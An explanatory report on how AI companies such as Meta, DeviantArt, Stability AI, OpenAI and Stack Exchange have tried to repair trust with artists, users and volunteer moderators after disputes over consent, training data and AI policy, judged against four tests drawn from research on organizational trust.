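# How AI developers attempt to repair trust with communities they harmed

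## How the cases are judged

Trust repair is the effort to regain people's willingness to rely on a person or organization that has let them down. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have often needed it since 2022, as artists, writers, programmers and users organized against decisions about their work, their likenesses or the products they used every day. In July 2026, for example, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched an image generator that let people put any adult with a public Instagram account into a picture by tagging the account. Three days later it removed the tagging feature. Meta wrote in an update at the top of its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), that the feature had "missed the mark". It did not apologize or mention the pictures that people had already made.

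The Instagram users in that dispute were an affected group, meaning people whose work, likeness, labour or daily use was affected by a company's decision. In other disputes, the group is illustrators or novelists whose work became training data, which is the material, such as text, images or code, that an AI model learns from. A remedy is anything a company does to answer for a harm, such as apologizing, paying, deleting data, writing a new rule or reversing itself, which means withdrawing or changing the decision that caused the complaint.

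Many of the disputes are about consent. An opt-out rule lets a company use material unless its owner objects, while an opt-in rule requires the owner's agreement first. Meta's tool was opt-out. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), account holders had to turn off sharing themselves, and Meta did not notify them when someone made an image with their likeness. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out, while the talent agency CAA wanted Meta to ask people first. Actors who follow the union's advice still have to watch for new features and find the setting for each one, whereas CAA's rule would have made Meta responsible for getting permission. An opt-out rule also lets a company use material from people who never hear about the rule.

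### Trust and cooperation

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Trusting an AI company, in this sense, means being willing to depend on it because one expects it to act competently and fairly. Cooperation is behavior that benefits the company, such as contributing answers, licensing books, paying for a subscription or moderating a forum. An outsider can observe cooperation but has to infer trust, because trust is a state of mind.

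People often cooperate with a party they distrust. Mayer and colleagues give several possible reasons: an outside control would punish deceit, nothing important is at stake, the other party's own motives would lead it to do what they want, or there is no alternative. An author can cash a settlement cheque without trusting the company, because the author then has the money and takes no risk on the company's future conduct. A subscriber who distrusts the company may likewise keep paying for its chatbot because no competing product does the same job.

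Predictability is also not enough for trust. A company with a clear, published policy of training on whatever its customers upload is predictable, but a customer may refuse to rely on it because they know what it will do with their data.

The difference matters most for legal remedies. A binding commitment is a promise that someone outside the company can enforce through a contract, a court order or an agreed procedure. It can bring people back by reducing what they stand to lose, even if they think no better of the company. Mayer and colleagues cite earlier research that describes legal controls as weak, impersonal substitutes for trust. This objection is serious in a workplace, where people have to rely on each other daily in ways no contract covers. It matters less for an illustrator who wants her drawings left out of a data set and doesn't want a relationship with the company.

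Mayer and colleagues modeled one individual's trust in another within an organization, so applying their model to thousands of artists and a corporation goes somewhat beyond its original scope. They also treat a general readiness to trust as a stable trait that varies from person to person. A claim such as "artists no longer trust the company" therefore summarizes a range of attitudes that usually nobody has measured.

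### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished two responses to a firm or organization that is getting worse. Exit means leaving, as when a member quits or a customer switches to a competitor. Voice means complaining and pressing for change from within. Hirschman (2008) later noted in *Exit and voice* that the two can go together. A user can, for example, both sign a petition and cancel a subscription. In *AI Didn’t Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) applied the scheme to a 2023 strike by volunteers at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In their account, people usually strike or leave en masse after complaint has failed and their loyalty to the platform has worn away. Following Hirschman, they place strikes on the border between voice and exit. Strikers withhold their work without leaving for good,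 often because they lack an alternative that would make a threat to leave credible. For a Stack Exchange contributor, that alternative would be another working site on which to answer questions.

Some affected groups have hardly any means of exit, which leaves them with voice and the courts. A novelist whose book was used as training data may never have had an account to close, and an artist cannot undo a model's training on their drawings by deleting the gallery.

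### Competence and integrity

How much trust a company loses depends partly on what people think went wrong. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) separates two grounds for trust. Competence-based trust is the perception that someone has the technical and interpersonal skills a job requires, and integrity-based trust is the perception that they keep to principles one finds acceptable. A chatbot update that makes answers worse looks like a failure of competence, while training on customers' files after promising not to looks like a failure of integrity.

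People weigh evidence about skill and honesty differently, which Kim and colleagues explain using earlier psychological research. Most people assume that a skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while an unskilled person can only perform badly. They therefore treat one success as good evidence of skill, but one failure as weak evidence of its absence. They reason the opposite way about honesty, because they assume that a dishonest person may behave honestly when watched or when it is useful, but that an honest person never cheats. One dishonest act therefore counts heavily, and later good behaviour does little to offset it. This makes it risky to apologise for a breach of integrity, because the apology confirms the breach.

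The same act can be judged as a failure of competence or of integrity. Kim and colleagues showed participants a video of a job applicant whose references said she had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version they said she didn't know the relevant tax code, and in the other they said she did it on purpose. In a pilot study with 71 students, the unproven accusation alone lowered ratings of both her competence and her integrity in both versions. Kim and colleagues suggest that some of this spillover may have occurred because the video stopped right after the accusation, which left viewers wondering what else would come out.

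AI companies and their critics disagree about whether a case shows a misjudgement or bad character. The phrase "missed the mark" describes a misjudgement. J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen made a charge about character when he told Axios that Meta had "once again chosen the creepiest possible path". Deciding between such descriptions takes evidence of what a company knew and when, and a case may fit both until that evidence comes out, often only through a lawsuit or a leak.

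Kim and colleagues also expect trust to be harder to repair than to win initially. Strangers tend to trust each other until they see a reason not to. A violation removes that presumption and can push trust below its starting level, and people still remember it vividly while the offender tries to show better conduct. However, their experiments concern parties with little or no shared history, whereas a volunteer who has moderated a forum for ten years has built up both goodwill and grievances.

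### Four tests

The same four questions apply to every company. Did the practice stop? Did the company remedy the past harm? Did the change last? Did people resume cooperating, and by what measure?

A practice counts as stopped when the company has ended it for everyone it affected. A new opt-out does not meet that standard, because the company keeps using the material of people who don't object, though it may be better than no choice. Dropping the practice in one product but continuing it in another under a different name does not meet the standard either. If the complaint is that a company took something away, such as a chatbot users had grown attached to, stopping means giving it back.

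A reversal protects people only from future use of their work, so past harm needs a separate remedy. Payment is the most tangible one, but a settlement can leave out people who suffered the same treatment as those it covers. Deleting a book from a company's files does not by itself remove what a model learned from it. Apologies require less of a developer and may still matter to people whose main grievance was that nobody asked them. Kim and colleagues define an apology as a statement that acknowledges both responsibility and regret, and Meta's update does not meet that definition.

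Judging whether a change will last partly requires waiting. Online communities have sometimes won concessions from the platforms that host them, but Wu and colleagues observe that these were often temporary. Promises from the summer of 2026 are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether they will hold. A binding commitment gives some early evidence that a change will last, because breaking it has consequences. A statement on a company's website is much weaker evidence, since the company can rewrite the page at any time.

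The measure of resumed cooperation depends on the group. It might be answers posted or hours moderated by volunteers, licences signed by authors, or renewals by subscribers. The figure should be compared with one from before the dispute, and it should cover the people who objected, because a company can gain a million users while every illustrator who protested stays away. Opt-in enrolments are better evidence than the number of people who have not opted out, because enrolling takes a decision, while the second number includes everyone who never learned that they could opt out. Settlement claims are weak evidence of cooperation, because claimants give the company nothing beyond an end to the lawsuit.

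None of these tests shows that the complaint was right. A company may reasonably argue that the law permits what it did, or that giving in would harm other users, and its refusal to reverse course should then be judged on its merits.

### Limits of the evidence

Well-known disputes over-represent reversals, because a company that backs down gives reporters a story with a beginning and an end. Meta's three-day feature was covered as far away as Singapore, in The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). A few weeks later, *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) discussed it alongside an AI feature in Google Earth that had lasted a day. (Stan gives Meta's tool a week, but by Meta's own dates it lasted three days.) Features that drew complaints and stayed in place are harder to find, as are complaints from people without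 a union, an agency or a large following to publicize them. The record also lacks companies that avoided a dispute by consulting people before a launch, since they leave reporters little to cover, and their absence makes the industry look somewhat worse than it is.

Most companies publish no data on whether affected groups trust them, so the evidence is largely testimony from interested parties. Companies describe their motives favourably, while unions and agencies speak for members who want control over their work and often payment for it. Comparing the two accounts exposes disagreements about fact, but it does not show what most users or artists thought, because they have not commented publicly.

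Usage figures are easier to get but easy to misread. Stack Overflow, a programming site and the largest in the Stack Exchange network, lost activity after chatbots arrived. Burtch and colleagues, in 2024 research that Wu and colleagues cite, estimated that generative AI itself reduced activity there, particularly among new users. Another 2024 analysis, by Li, found substantial falls in the number and quality of answers, particularly among heavy users. Some of the missing contributors may have been angry with the company over the strike or the policies behind it, while others presumably had a faster way to get their code working. Rising figures don't necessarily show restored trust either, because subscriptions can grow after a scandal when the product improves or a rival raises its prices.

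Cases in which a company refused to change course help with some of these problems. If subscribers stayed with a company that conceded nothing, there is less reason to credit a reversal when subscribers return to another company. Refusals also show when protest stops working, for instance when the people objecting have nothing more that the company needs. Even with refusals included, a dozen or so disputes that made the news are far from a random sample. They can show that a particular promise failed, or that people came back after a particular remedy, but not what share of protests succeed.

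## Opt-outs that DeviantArt, Stability AI and OpenAI offered artists

An image generator is an AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Developers train it on captioned pictures, and it needs a very large number of them to learn which visual features tend to go with words such as "heron" or "watercolour". In 2022 the open web was the cheapest source. LAION, a German non-profit that received funding from the company Stability AI, took image addresses and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and published them as the data set LAION-5B. Stability AI's generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on parts of it.

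Because LAION had published its list, outsiders could look through it. In August 2022, *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images*, by the programmer Simon Willison, described a search tool that he and Andy Baio had built for a small part of Stable Diffusion's training data. Baio also analysed which websites and artists the images came from. A month later, the artist collective Spawning opened Have I Been Trained, a site for searching all 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B, according to DesignTAXI's *New Website Tells You If Your Images Have Been Fed To Art-Generating*.

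Midjourney had meanwhile opened to the public in July, Stable Diffusion in August and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in September. Users could ask for a picture in the style of a named artist. An illustrator could discover that autumn that her drawings were in the training data and that strangers were typing her name to get imitations. Karla Ortiz (2023), an artist and plaintiff in the lawsuit against Stability AI, later told a US Senate committee that the companies had chosen to "neither ask for permission nor ask for forgiveness".

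### DeviantArt's change of default

DeviantArt is an online gallery with more than 60 million registered members. On 11 November 2022 it launched DreamUp, an image generator that ran on Stable Diffusion. It also introduced a label that artists could use to tell outside developers not to train on their work. The label was initially off by default. Members had to switch it on for each work separately, and many had uploaded thousands, according to Artnet News' *DeviantArt's New A.I. Generator Angers Artists*. Less than 12 hours later, after artists objected, DeviantArt turned the label on by default.

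Under DeviantArt's new rule, set out in *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets*, every upload carries the label unless the artist allows training. DeviantArt puts the instruction "noimageai" in the code of the artwork's page and sends a similar one, "noai", when someone downloads the image directly. Its terms of service require developers who train on material from the site to leave out anything with either instruction.

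Accounts differ on what the original default allowed. Artnet News reported that every work on the site was available for DreamUp to scrape. DeviantArt denied this in its launch announcement, *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp*, and wrote that it had never used members' uploads to train DreamUp or added them to anyone else's data. The denial may be accurate without addressing the complaint, because a member's drawings could have contributed to DreamUp without DeviantArt handing them over. DeviantArt acknowledged that others had scraped its site without permission to build training data, and DreamUp ran on a model trained on data of that kind.

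The new default could not change that, and it depended on outside developers to read and obey the label. One artist called the system "basically just a tag" in Dazed's *I feel betrayed*. Popular Science's *DeviantArt's AI image generator aims to give more power to artists* reported three days after the launch that others were still angry that DreamUp used Stable Diffusion at all.

DeviantArt also let artists apply to have their names blocked in DreamUp prompts. Because the block acts on the prompt, it can work on a model that has already been trained. But DeviantArt's staff decided which artists qualified, and users could still describe a style without naming anyone.

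DeviantArt's 2026 version of the announcement keeps the default and adds a tool for editing the labels in bulk, which addresses the original complaint about labour. But in slides posted by the Toulouse School of Economics, Lin compared the change in artists' publishing after DreamUp's launch with the change in a comparison group, and estimated that the launch led digital artists who did not use AI to publish 21% less on DeviantArt. Artists who also had Instagram accounts held back work only from DeviantArt. Their Instagram posts should have fallen too if they had been drawing less or had become afraid of scraping everywhere, so the decline looks like a response to DeviantArt in particular. It came despite DeviantArt's reversal on the first day. Some of the decline may reflect dislike of a gallery filling up with generated pictures rather than anger about training.

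### Stability AI and the Spawning registry

In December 2022 Stability AI promised not to train its next model, Stable Diffusion 3, on images that artists registered through Have I Been Trained. Mat Dryhurst of Spawning told MIT Technology Review that artists had "around a couple of weeks" to act, though the deadline was eventually 3 March 2023. VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3* reported that Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, pointed out that Spawning would also take requests from artists who wanted to be included. Stability AI could still train on the work of artists who made no request.

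To register a drawing, illustrators searched for it on Spawning's site using keywords, such as their name or the drawing's subject. The site showed matching pictures from LAION-5B, and illustrators marked the ones that were theirs. Spawning checked each claim by hand and gave developers access to the results through an API. Before training, Stability AI was supposed to compare its list of images with the registry and drop the matches.

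Suppose an illustrator posts a drawing on her website, a fan reposts it, and a shop uses it on a product page. LAION-5B might then contain three entries for the same picture, each with a different web address. If she registers only the copy on her own website, the model can still learn from the other two, and she may never find them if their captions leave out her name. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) consider it impossible for owners to opt out every copy of a work, or to do so with every AI system. They work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns a great deal of music and film, so they have an interest in stronger control for owners. OpenAI, which has the opposite interest, has described the same problem with copies.

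Searching also takes time. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* reports that no tool for removing all of one artist's images at once was ready before the deadline. Some artists also objected to giving a website more data about themselves to leave a data set they had never agreed to join. Artists have to repeat the work for developers who do not use the registry. Hutiri and colleagues compare ten technical proposals for expressing owners' preferences, which differ in where the owner has to put the instruction and what it can forbid.

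Even a complete registration only affects future training. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion had already learned from the heron, and people who had downloaded them could keep using them. OpenAI, in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), told the British government that developers cannot currently make a model "forget" the patterns it has learned from a piece of data. Hutiri and colleagues add that developers can train new models on the output of old ones, after which nobody can trace the artists whose work made that output possible.

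The registry also has no power over a developer who ignores it. Hutiri and colleagues cite researchers who found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, another large image data set. They also cite evidence that web crawlers comply less as a site's instructions become more restrictive. To check whether Stability AI had kept its promise, an outsider would need the list of images it used for Stable Diffusion 3. A published list for the earlier versions had allowed artists to find their work.

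### How much the registry removed

In March 2023 Spawning announced that the registry held 80 million images. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that slightly more than 40,000 of these came from people who used the website. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation, a portfolio site for artists, and large rights holders such as the stock-photo company Shutterstock.

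The 80 million images in Spawning's opt-out registry were at most 3.5% of the about 2.3 billion used to train Stable Diffusion. The share may be lower because Spawning counted images anywhere in LAION-5B, and some of them may not have been used for training. The 80 million were about 1.4% of all 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B. People registered 40,000 of the images themselves, which is 0.05% of the registry and at most one in 57,500 of the training images.

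The 80 million registered images were a small percentage of the 2.3 billion in the training data, and The Decoder called the total a drop in the bucket. The percentage doesn't show how many artists objected, because the training data also includes pictures by people who are not artists, and no one knows how many of the images belong to someone who would have refused. A single agreement with a company removed far more images than thousands of searches by hand, so a platform's default can protect artists who never hear of the registry. These defaults also make the total a poor measure of opinion, since many of the registered images do not represent a choice by the artist.

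Spawning kept the registry running and began work on an alternative to scraped data. TechCrunch's *Spawning wants to build more ethical AI training datasets* (2024) reports that by June 2024 it was testing Source.Plus, a service meant to give developers better-sourced training data, and still counted Stability AI and the AI platform Hugging Face as partners. A catalogue entry, *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, records a new feature on Have I Been Trained in September 2025 and classifies the registry as a "preference signal", a fair description because developers can choose whether to follow it.

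### OpenAI's Media Manager

In May 2024 OpenAI proposed Media Manager, a tool meant to solve the problem of copies. OpenAI conceded in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) that existing opt-outs were "incomplete solutions", since many creators do not control the websites on which their work appears. With Media Manager, people would tell OpenAI what they owned and whether it could train on it. Software would then recognize the work wherever it appeared, whether it was text, image, audio or video. The illustrator of the heron would register the drawing once, and OpenAI would look for the reposts. OpenAI said it aimed to have the tool in place by 2025.

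Critics pointed out that OpenAI's planned tool would do nothing about past scraping, Goldman (2024) reported the next day in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*. In remarks that the law firm Dorsey republished, the copyright lawyer Evan Everist argued that owners have no duty to tell others in advance not to infringe their copyright, and that the tool might be more about public relations.

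The deadline passed without a release. OpenAI's last update had come in August 2024, when a spokesperson said that the tool was still in development, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). A former employee told TechCrunch, in a passage quoted by Tsai (2025), in *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool*, "I don't remember anyone working on it." That is one anonymous person's recollection, and a large company may have work under way that a given employee never sees. There is still no public sign, as of late 2026, that OpenAI has released Media Manager. (It did later move away from an opt-out rule in its video generator, Sora.)

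Media Manager is the weakest of the three remedies because it gave artists nothing they could use. OpenAI could still cite its plan for the tool as evidence of good faith. Ed Newton-Rex, who founded a non-profit that certifies AI companies for training with consent, told TechCrunch that even if the tool were finished, most creators would "never even hear about it", but companies would use it to defend taking their work.

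### The developers' case for opt-outs

OpenAI holds that training on public material is lawful in the United States under fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. On that view, an opt-out is a courtesy that the law does not require. OpenAI also argued to the British government that requiring permission first would slow development, involve complex negotiations and most benefit the largest technology companies, which already hold a lot of data and can afford to license more. Some tools that need such data, including translation and spam detection, do not compete with artists. An opt-out also lets developers use material whose owners nobody can find, which an opt-in rule would forbid.

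Spawning defended opt-outs only as a stopgap until regulation or industry standards arrived. EU law already gave them some backing. Open Future explained that it lets owners exclude their work from text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis on which AI training relies, except when academic research institutions do the mining. This right comes closer to a binding commitment than anything DeviantArt or Stability AI offered.

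OpenAI did not want Britain to adopt a similar rule. If owners could reserve their rights collectively and easily, it warned, there was a risk that "most copyrighted data will become unavailable" for training. This is an awkward argument for a company that offers opt-outs out of respect for creators' choices. It implies that the present supply of data depends on objecting being difficult. OpenAI could reply that collective bodies would withdraw works whose makers do not mind, and the Spawning figures show that large partners can withdraw images by the million. But asking the makers individually would settle that, and OpenAI opposed a licensing duty precisely because it would amount to an opt-in system. (The government has since abandoned its opt-out proposal, as the Law Gazette reported.)

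### What artists say

For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), Taylor, Mire and colleagues asked 15 queer artists in the United States about AI training without consent, in interviews between March and May 2024. One participant, who makes textiles, ceramics and prints, worried about old photographs of their work on a forgotten blog. The artist said an opt-out would not help because nobody can be certain "if you opt out that your choice is actually being respected". They had stopped putting art online and now showed it only in person.

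Opting out requires trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because the artist has to believe that the developer will check the list and drop the image but cannot see whether it does. Opt-outs therefore work better for artists who still trust the company than for those who complained because they did not.

Taylor and colleagues interviewed only fifteen people, so their study cannot show how common this view is. They recruited through Reddit and Twitter and invited both supporters and opponents of AI, but those who replied were mostly critical. Only one interviewee earned a living mainly from art. The interviewees also disagreed about which problems consent would solve. One thought that asking first would make AI "a lot more ethical" but still feared that people would use the resulting model to make degrading pictures.

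A larger survey of 203 artists, mostly illustrators and digital artists in North America, found similar caution among professionals. According to UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers*, 60% had cut back on what they shared online and two-thirds had used Glaze. Glaze and a related tool, Nightshade, interfere with AI training by altering an image before the artist posts it. Unlike a registry, they do not need the developer's cooperation. Nearly all the artists (96%) wanted a tool to deter AI crawlers, yet most were unfamiliar with robots.txt, the file a website uses to list what crawlers should not access. The researchers recruited through Discord and professional networks, which probably reached artists already following the dispute, so the figures may overstate how many have changed their habits.

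Artists as a whole hold more mixed views. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalysed an earlier survey of 252 practising artists in the United States. Of these, 60 saw AI art models purely as a threat and 44 purely as a positive development, while 55 (21.8%) agreed with both descriptions. The most common combination of answers came from 18 people who saw AI as both threatening and useful, wanted disclosure and artists' ownership, and were willing to donate their work as training data. These 18 would presumably agree if a company asked to use their work. But the sample contained 108 painters and only six illustrators, so it is weak evidence about illustrators, who led the protests.

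### The artists' lawsuit

None of the three remedies paid artists for past training. A group of artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt over this in January 2023, two months after DeviantArt had changed its default, and later added Runway, another company involved in developing Stable Diffusion. The suit was the first copyright class action against makers of image generators.

Nearly four years later, the court has not decided whether training Stable Diffusion on artists' work in 2022 was lawful, or whether the named artists may represent others in the same position. On 28 September 2026, Judge William Orrick granted the artists' request for a longer schedule and moved the hearing on both questions to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

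The companies have conceded nothing in the meantime. On 12 October 2026, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked a court to dismiss a separate suit by EVOX Productions over about 104,000 car photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that the companies argue the claims came too late and the training was fair use in any case.

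## The Stack Exchange strike and its negotiated settlement

In June 2023, volunteers at Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites stopped moderating in protest at a rule about AI-generated answers. About eight weeks later they had a written agreement. They had more leverage than the artists who objected to image generators in 2022, because the company that runs the sites relied on their work every day, while the artists had little left to withhold once developers had their pictures.

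Stack Exchange, Inc. trades under the name of its largest site, Stack Overflow. It sells data to AI developers and builds AI features, but it is not a frontier lab (a developer of the most capable AI models). Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) carries advertisements for both businesses. Stack Data Licensing sells answers written by volunteers, advertised as "decades of verified, technical knowledge" for improving AI. Stack Internal is a knowledge system for companies that use AI.

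### The volunteers and their archive

The network has 173 sites, on subjects from programming to English usage, and Wu and colleagues put its audience at over 100 million visitors a month. Someone who asks why a program crashes may get five answers. Readers vote on them, and those with the most votes appear first. Votes also earn reputation points for the people who wrote the answers, giving them powers such as editing other people's posts, closing questions and deleting bad answers. Each site elects a few moderators to handle harder cases, including suspensions.

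Stack Exchange does not pay its contributors. They told Wu and colleagues that they valued building a reliable, free reference that strangers would find through a search engine, and liked getting credit for it. One former moderator said the voting system saves readers from going through a hundred forum posts to find the one that works.

This sorting also makes the archive useful to AI developers. Code copied from a random web page may not run, but a Stack Overflow page pairs a specific problem with several solutions, votes that show which ones readers preferred, and comments that point out mistakes. By 2026 the site held roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

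Contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt their posts, even commercially, as long as they credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms. The company had regularly released a copy of all these posts, called the data dump, since 2009, as Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange Creative Commons data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) recounts. The dump kept exit possible, in Hirschman's terms. Joel Spolsky, one of the founders, described it on the company's podcast as insurance that would let users take the latest copy and start a clean site if a future owner ruined the original.

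### How the strike began

In 2019 Stack Exchange removed a prominent moderator, known on the network as Monica, without warning and without clearly explaining why. Several other moderators resigned. A protest post, *Firing mods and forced relicensing* (2019), drew 166,000 views in about two months. It also objected to a change in the licence on people's contributions and asked whether the company still wanted to cooperate with the community.

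Years later, people told Wu and colleagues that the breakdown began with this episode. If the AI dispute had come in 2015, one former moderator said, "I don't think a strike would have occurred". By 2023, people who had watched the company dismiss Monica were less inclined to assume a bad policy was a mistake.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, newcomers to Stack Overflow pasted in its answers to collect reputation points, often without checking them. The answers read well but were frequently wrong, so a moderator needed far longer to judge one than a user needed to post it. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers within weeks.

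On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop removing answers on suspicion that AI had written them, except in very narrow circumstances. The next day it published a different policy and barred moderators from revealing how the two differed. The company complained that moderators relied on unreliable AI detectors and were driving away newcomers. The worry is reasonable, because a person suspended for an answer they wrote themselves is unlikely to come back. Moderators replied that they mainly used other signs, and that the company had not asked them.

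The company had also stopped the data dump without telling users. A former database engineer there, who posts as AMtwo, later published part of a conversation from 28 March 2023 with the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar. Chandrasekar asked how long restarting the upload would take, then told AMtwo to disable it "for now". AMtwo warned that users would notice and suggested telling them first. In May the company laid off 58 employees, including AMtwo.

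In June, a few days into the strike, community members noticed that the data dump was missing. The chief technology officer, Jody Bailey, said the company wanted to keep AI developers from misusing the data, though DevClass pointed out that the licence expressly allows commercial use. Strikers added the return of the dump to their demands.

Chandrasekar had argued in an April interview with Wired, which *The data dump diversion* (2023) quotes, that AI developers should pay the platforms whose content they use so that "companies like us can reinvest back into our communities". Many contributors accepted this. A former community manager told Wu and colleagues that charging commercial users "wasn't a problem", but that cutting off researchers and future users was a serious violation.

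Moderators began coordinating on Discord on 1 June and published an open letter on 5 June. According to a negotiator's account in *Special thanks to Mithical*, the organizers hosted the letter on petition software revived from the 2019 protests. More than 100 signers were marked as moderators; the network had 541 moderators that August. The strikers stopped moderating, and many ordinary users stopped asking, answering and voting. Charcoal, a volunteer group that runs a spam-detection tool, joined the strike.

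Spam and unreviewed posts piled up quickly on the largest sites. A moderator told Wu and colleagues that a small site could cope with five days without moderation, but Stack Overflow's queues would fill immediately. The strike's force therefore depended heavily on the moderators of one site. *Reshaping platform governmentality*, another academic study of the dispute, argues that the strikers also used the platform's features to resist.

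The company conceded on the data dump first. On 13 June it promised to resume the dump, and it posted the last file on 16 June. Its vice president of community apologized for the confusing wording of the announcement, but not for stopping the dump without telling anyone. He said the company had only intended a pause. AMtwo disputes that the company always planned to resume, but Chandrasekar also spoke in their conversation of making a plan with the community team, which partly supports the company's account.

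### The terms of the agreement

The company asked the strikers to choose three representatives, and they elected moderators known as Cody Gray, Makyen and Mithical. The three negotiated with three employees for several weeks on a private Discord server, which had one administrator from each side. They posted the agreement on 2 August on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for discussing its own policies.

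Moderators regained the power to remove suspected AI answers. They could act on one sign that does not occur in human writing, or on several weaker signs. Moderators and experienced users could propose new signs, but an employee had to approve each one. The list of signs stayed private so that people could not learn to evade it. The company published its secret May instruction and agreed to test how accurately moderators could recognize AI text, the factual question behind the dispute.

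The most important change was to how the company makes rules. It must send moderators any binding network-wide policy at least seven business days before the policy takes effect, so that they can comment and have it revised, and must then publish it. Employees may not order moderators to act against users without a public policy that supports the action, although the company can keep enforcement details private when publishing them would help people cheat. Under these rules, moderators would have received the May instruction as a draft and had more than a week to object.

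The agreement guarantees moderators seven days to comment on a policy, but the company can still adopt it over their objections. For everyone else, the agreement only encourages consultation. Wu and colleagues credit the strikers with obliging the company to take feedback into account, and that is a real gain over 2019. They recommend going further and giving a platform's board a community representative who could block changes to moderation policy.

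The negotiators also outlined a way to enforce the Moderator Agreement, which sets out what moderators and the company owe each other. If moderators vote that the company has broken the agreement, the company must retract what it did and apologize publicly. This comes close to a binding commitment, because people outside the company decide whether it has complied. The provisional threshold was high, though. At least 20% of moderators had to vote and 90% of the voters had to agree. In August 2023, that meant about 108 moderators had to vote, with 97 of them in favour.

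The company also publicly committed to maintaining the data dump, the API (the interface that programs use to fetch posts) and a public query tool, free of charge and for the community's benefit. That promise was not part of the Moderator Agreement, so the voting procedure did not protect it.

### Who went back and who left

Moderators voted 50 to 0 to accept the terms and end the strike, and a poll of the wider community favored doing so by 130 to 7. Only 50 moderators took part in their vote, fewer than half the number needed to find the company in breach. The organizers called off the strike on 7 August. The groups that had joined it resumed work, which was what mattered most to the company, though each volunteer remained free to stay out.

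Some volunteers withheld judgement. In comments preserved in *Timeline for Moderation strike* (2023), one user called the company's acceptance quite satisfactory. Another replied that "the proof of the pudding is in the eating", and others wanted Chandrasekar to endorse the terms personally.

Wu and colleagues studied the aftermath using 2,070 messages from Meta Stack Exchange and interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Several people still distrusted the company despite the agreement. Some contributed less and put their effort into personal websites or other volunteer projects. Others left for Codidact, a non-profit question-and-answer site that former Stack Exchange contributors had started building after the 2019 dismissal. A few had used both sites since then and quit Stack Exchange only in 2023, when they added "moved to Codidact" to their usernames.

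Codidact offers contributors more say over how the site runs, but far fewer people use it. Its volunteers struggle to coordinate across time zones, and some interviewees found the design outdated. One interviewee said that communities fragment rather than migrate. Another, a contributor who stayed on Stack Exchange, explained that nowhere else had as many people giving careful answers.

Wu and colleagues held their interviews between August 2024 and April 2025, after the company had signed a deal with OpenAI and restricted the data dump again. The distrust they found may therefore have partly survived the strike settlement and partly developed afterward. The interviewees were also unusually committed. All but one had been active for at least five years, and the researchers recruited partly through a Discord server that moderators had created during the strike. Users who were less concerned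 and went back to answering questions are probably underrepresented.

### The OpenAI deal and the new download rules

heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* reports that the company announced a collaboration with Google on generative AI in February 2024 and a partnership with OpenAI in May. The second deal gave OpenAI access to the archive through a commercial interface, and OpenAI agreed to credit Stack Overflow in ChatGPT. Credit mattered to contributors, and a former moderator complained to Wu and colleagues that after 15 years of supplying data, "now we are not even mentioned". The licence requires credit to the person who wrote the answer, so a credit to the site still falls short of its terms.

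Some users protested by deleting or defacing their answers. Moderators restored the text, and one protester reported a seven-day suspension. The site could restore the answers because contributors cannot revoke the licence on what they have already posted. There is a good argument for doing so, since programmers still need those answers to fix problems, but it meant that contributors who left could not withdraw their work.

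The deal did not break the terms of August 2023, which did not cover commercial licensing. The next change is harder to reconcile with those terms. On 12 July 2024 the company announced that it would stop uploading the data dump to the Internet Archive, an independent library. Users would have to log in to Stack Exchange and download each site's file separately. They also had to agree to use the file only for "projects that do not include training a large language model", according to Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*. If someone passes the file on for such training, the company may refuse them future copies.

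The company argued that it needed safeguards to encourage AI developers to pay, and so invest in the community. This matches what Chandrasekar said before the strike. The dump remained free for ordinary users, so the company can say it kept its promise.

Critics pointed out that anyone who wanted the whole archive now had to download each site's data separately. In *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*, a user asked about a condition in the company's screenshot that prohibited passing the file to others without permission. This condition would have affected projects that convert the data into other formats for the public. Archive Team records a narrower condition.

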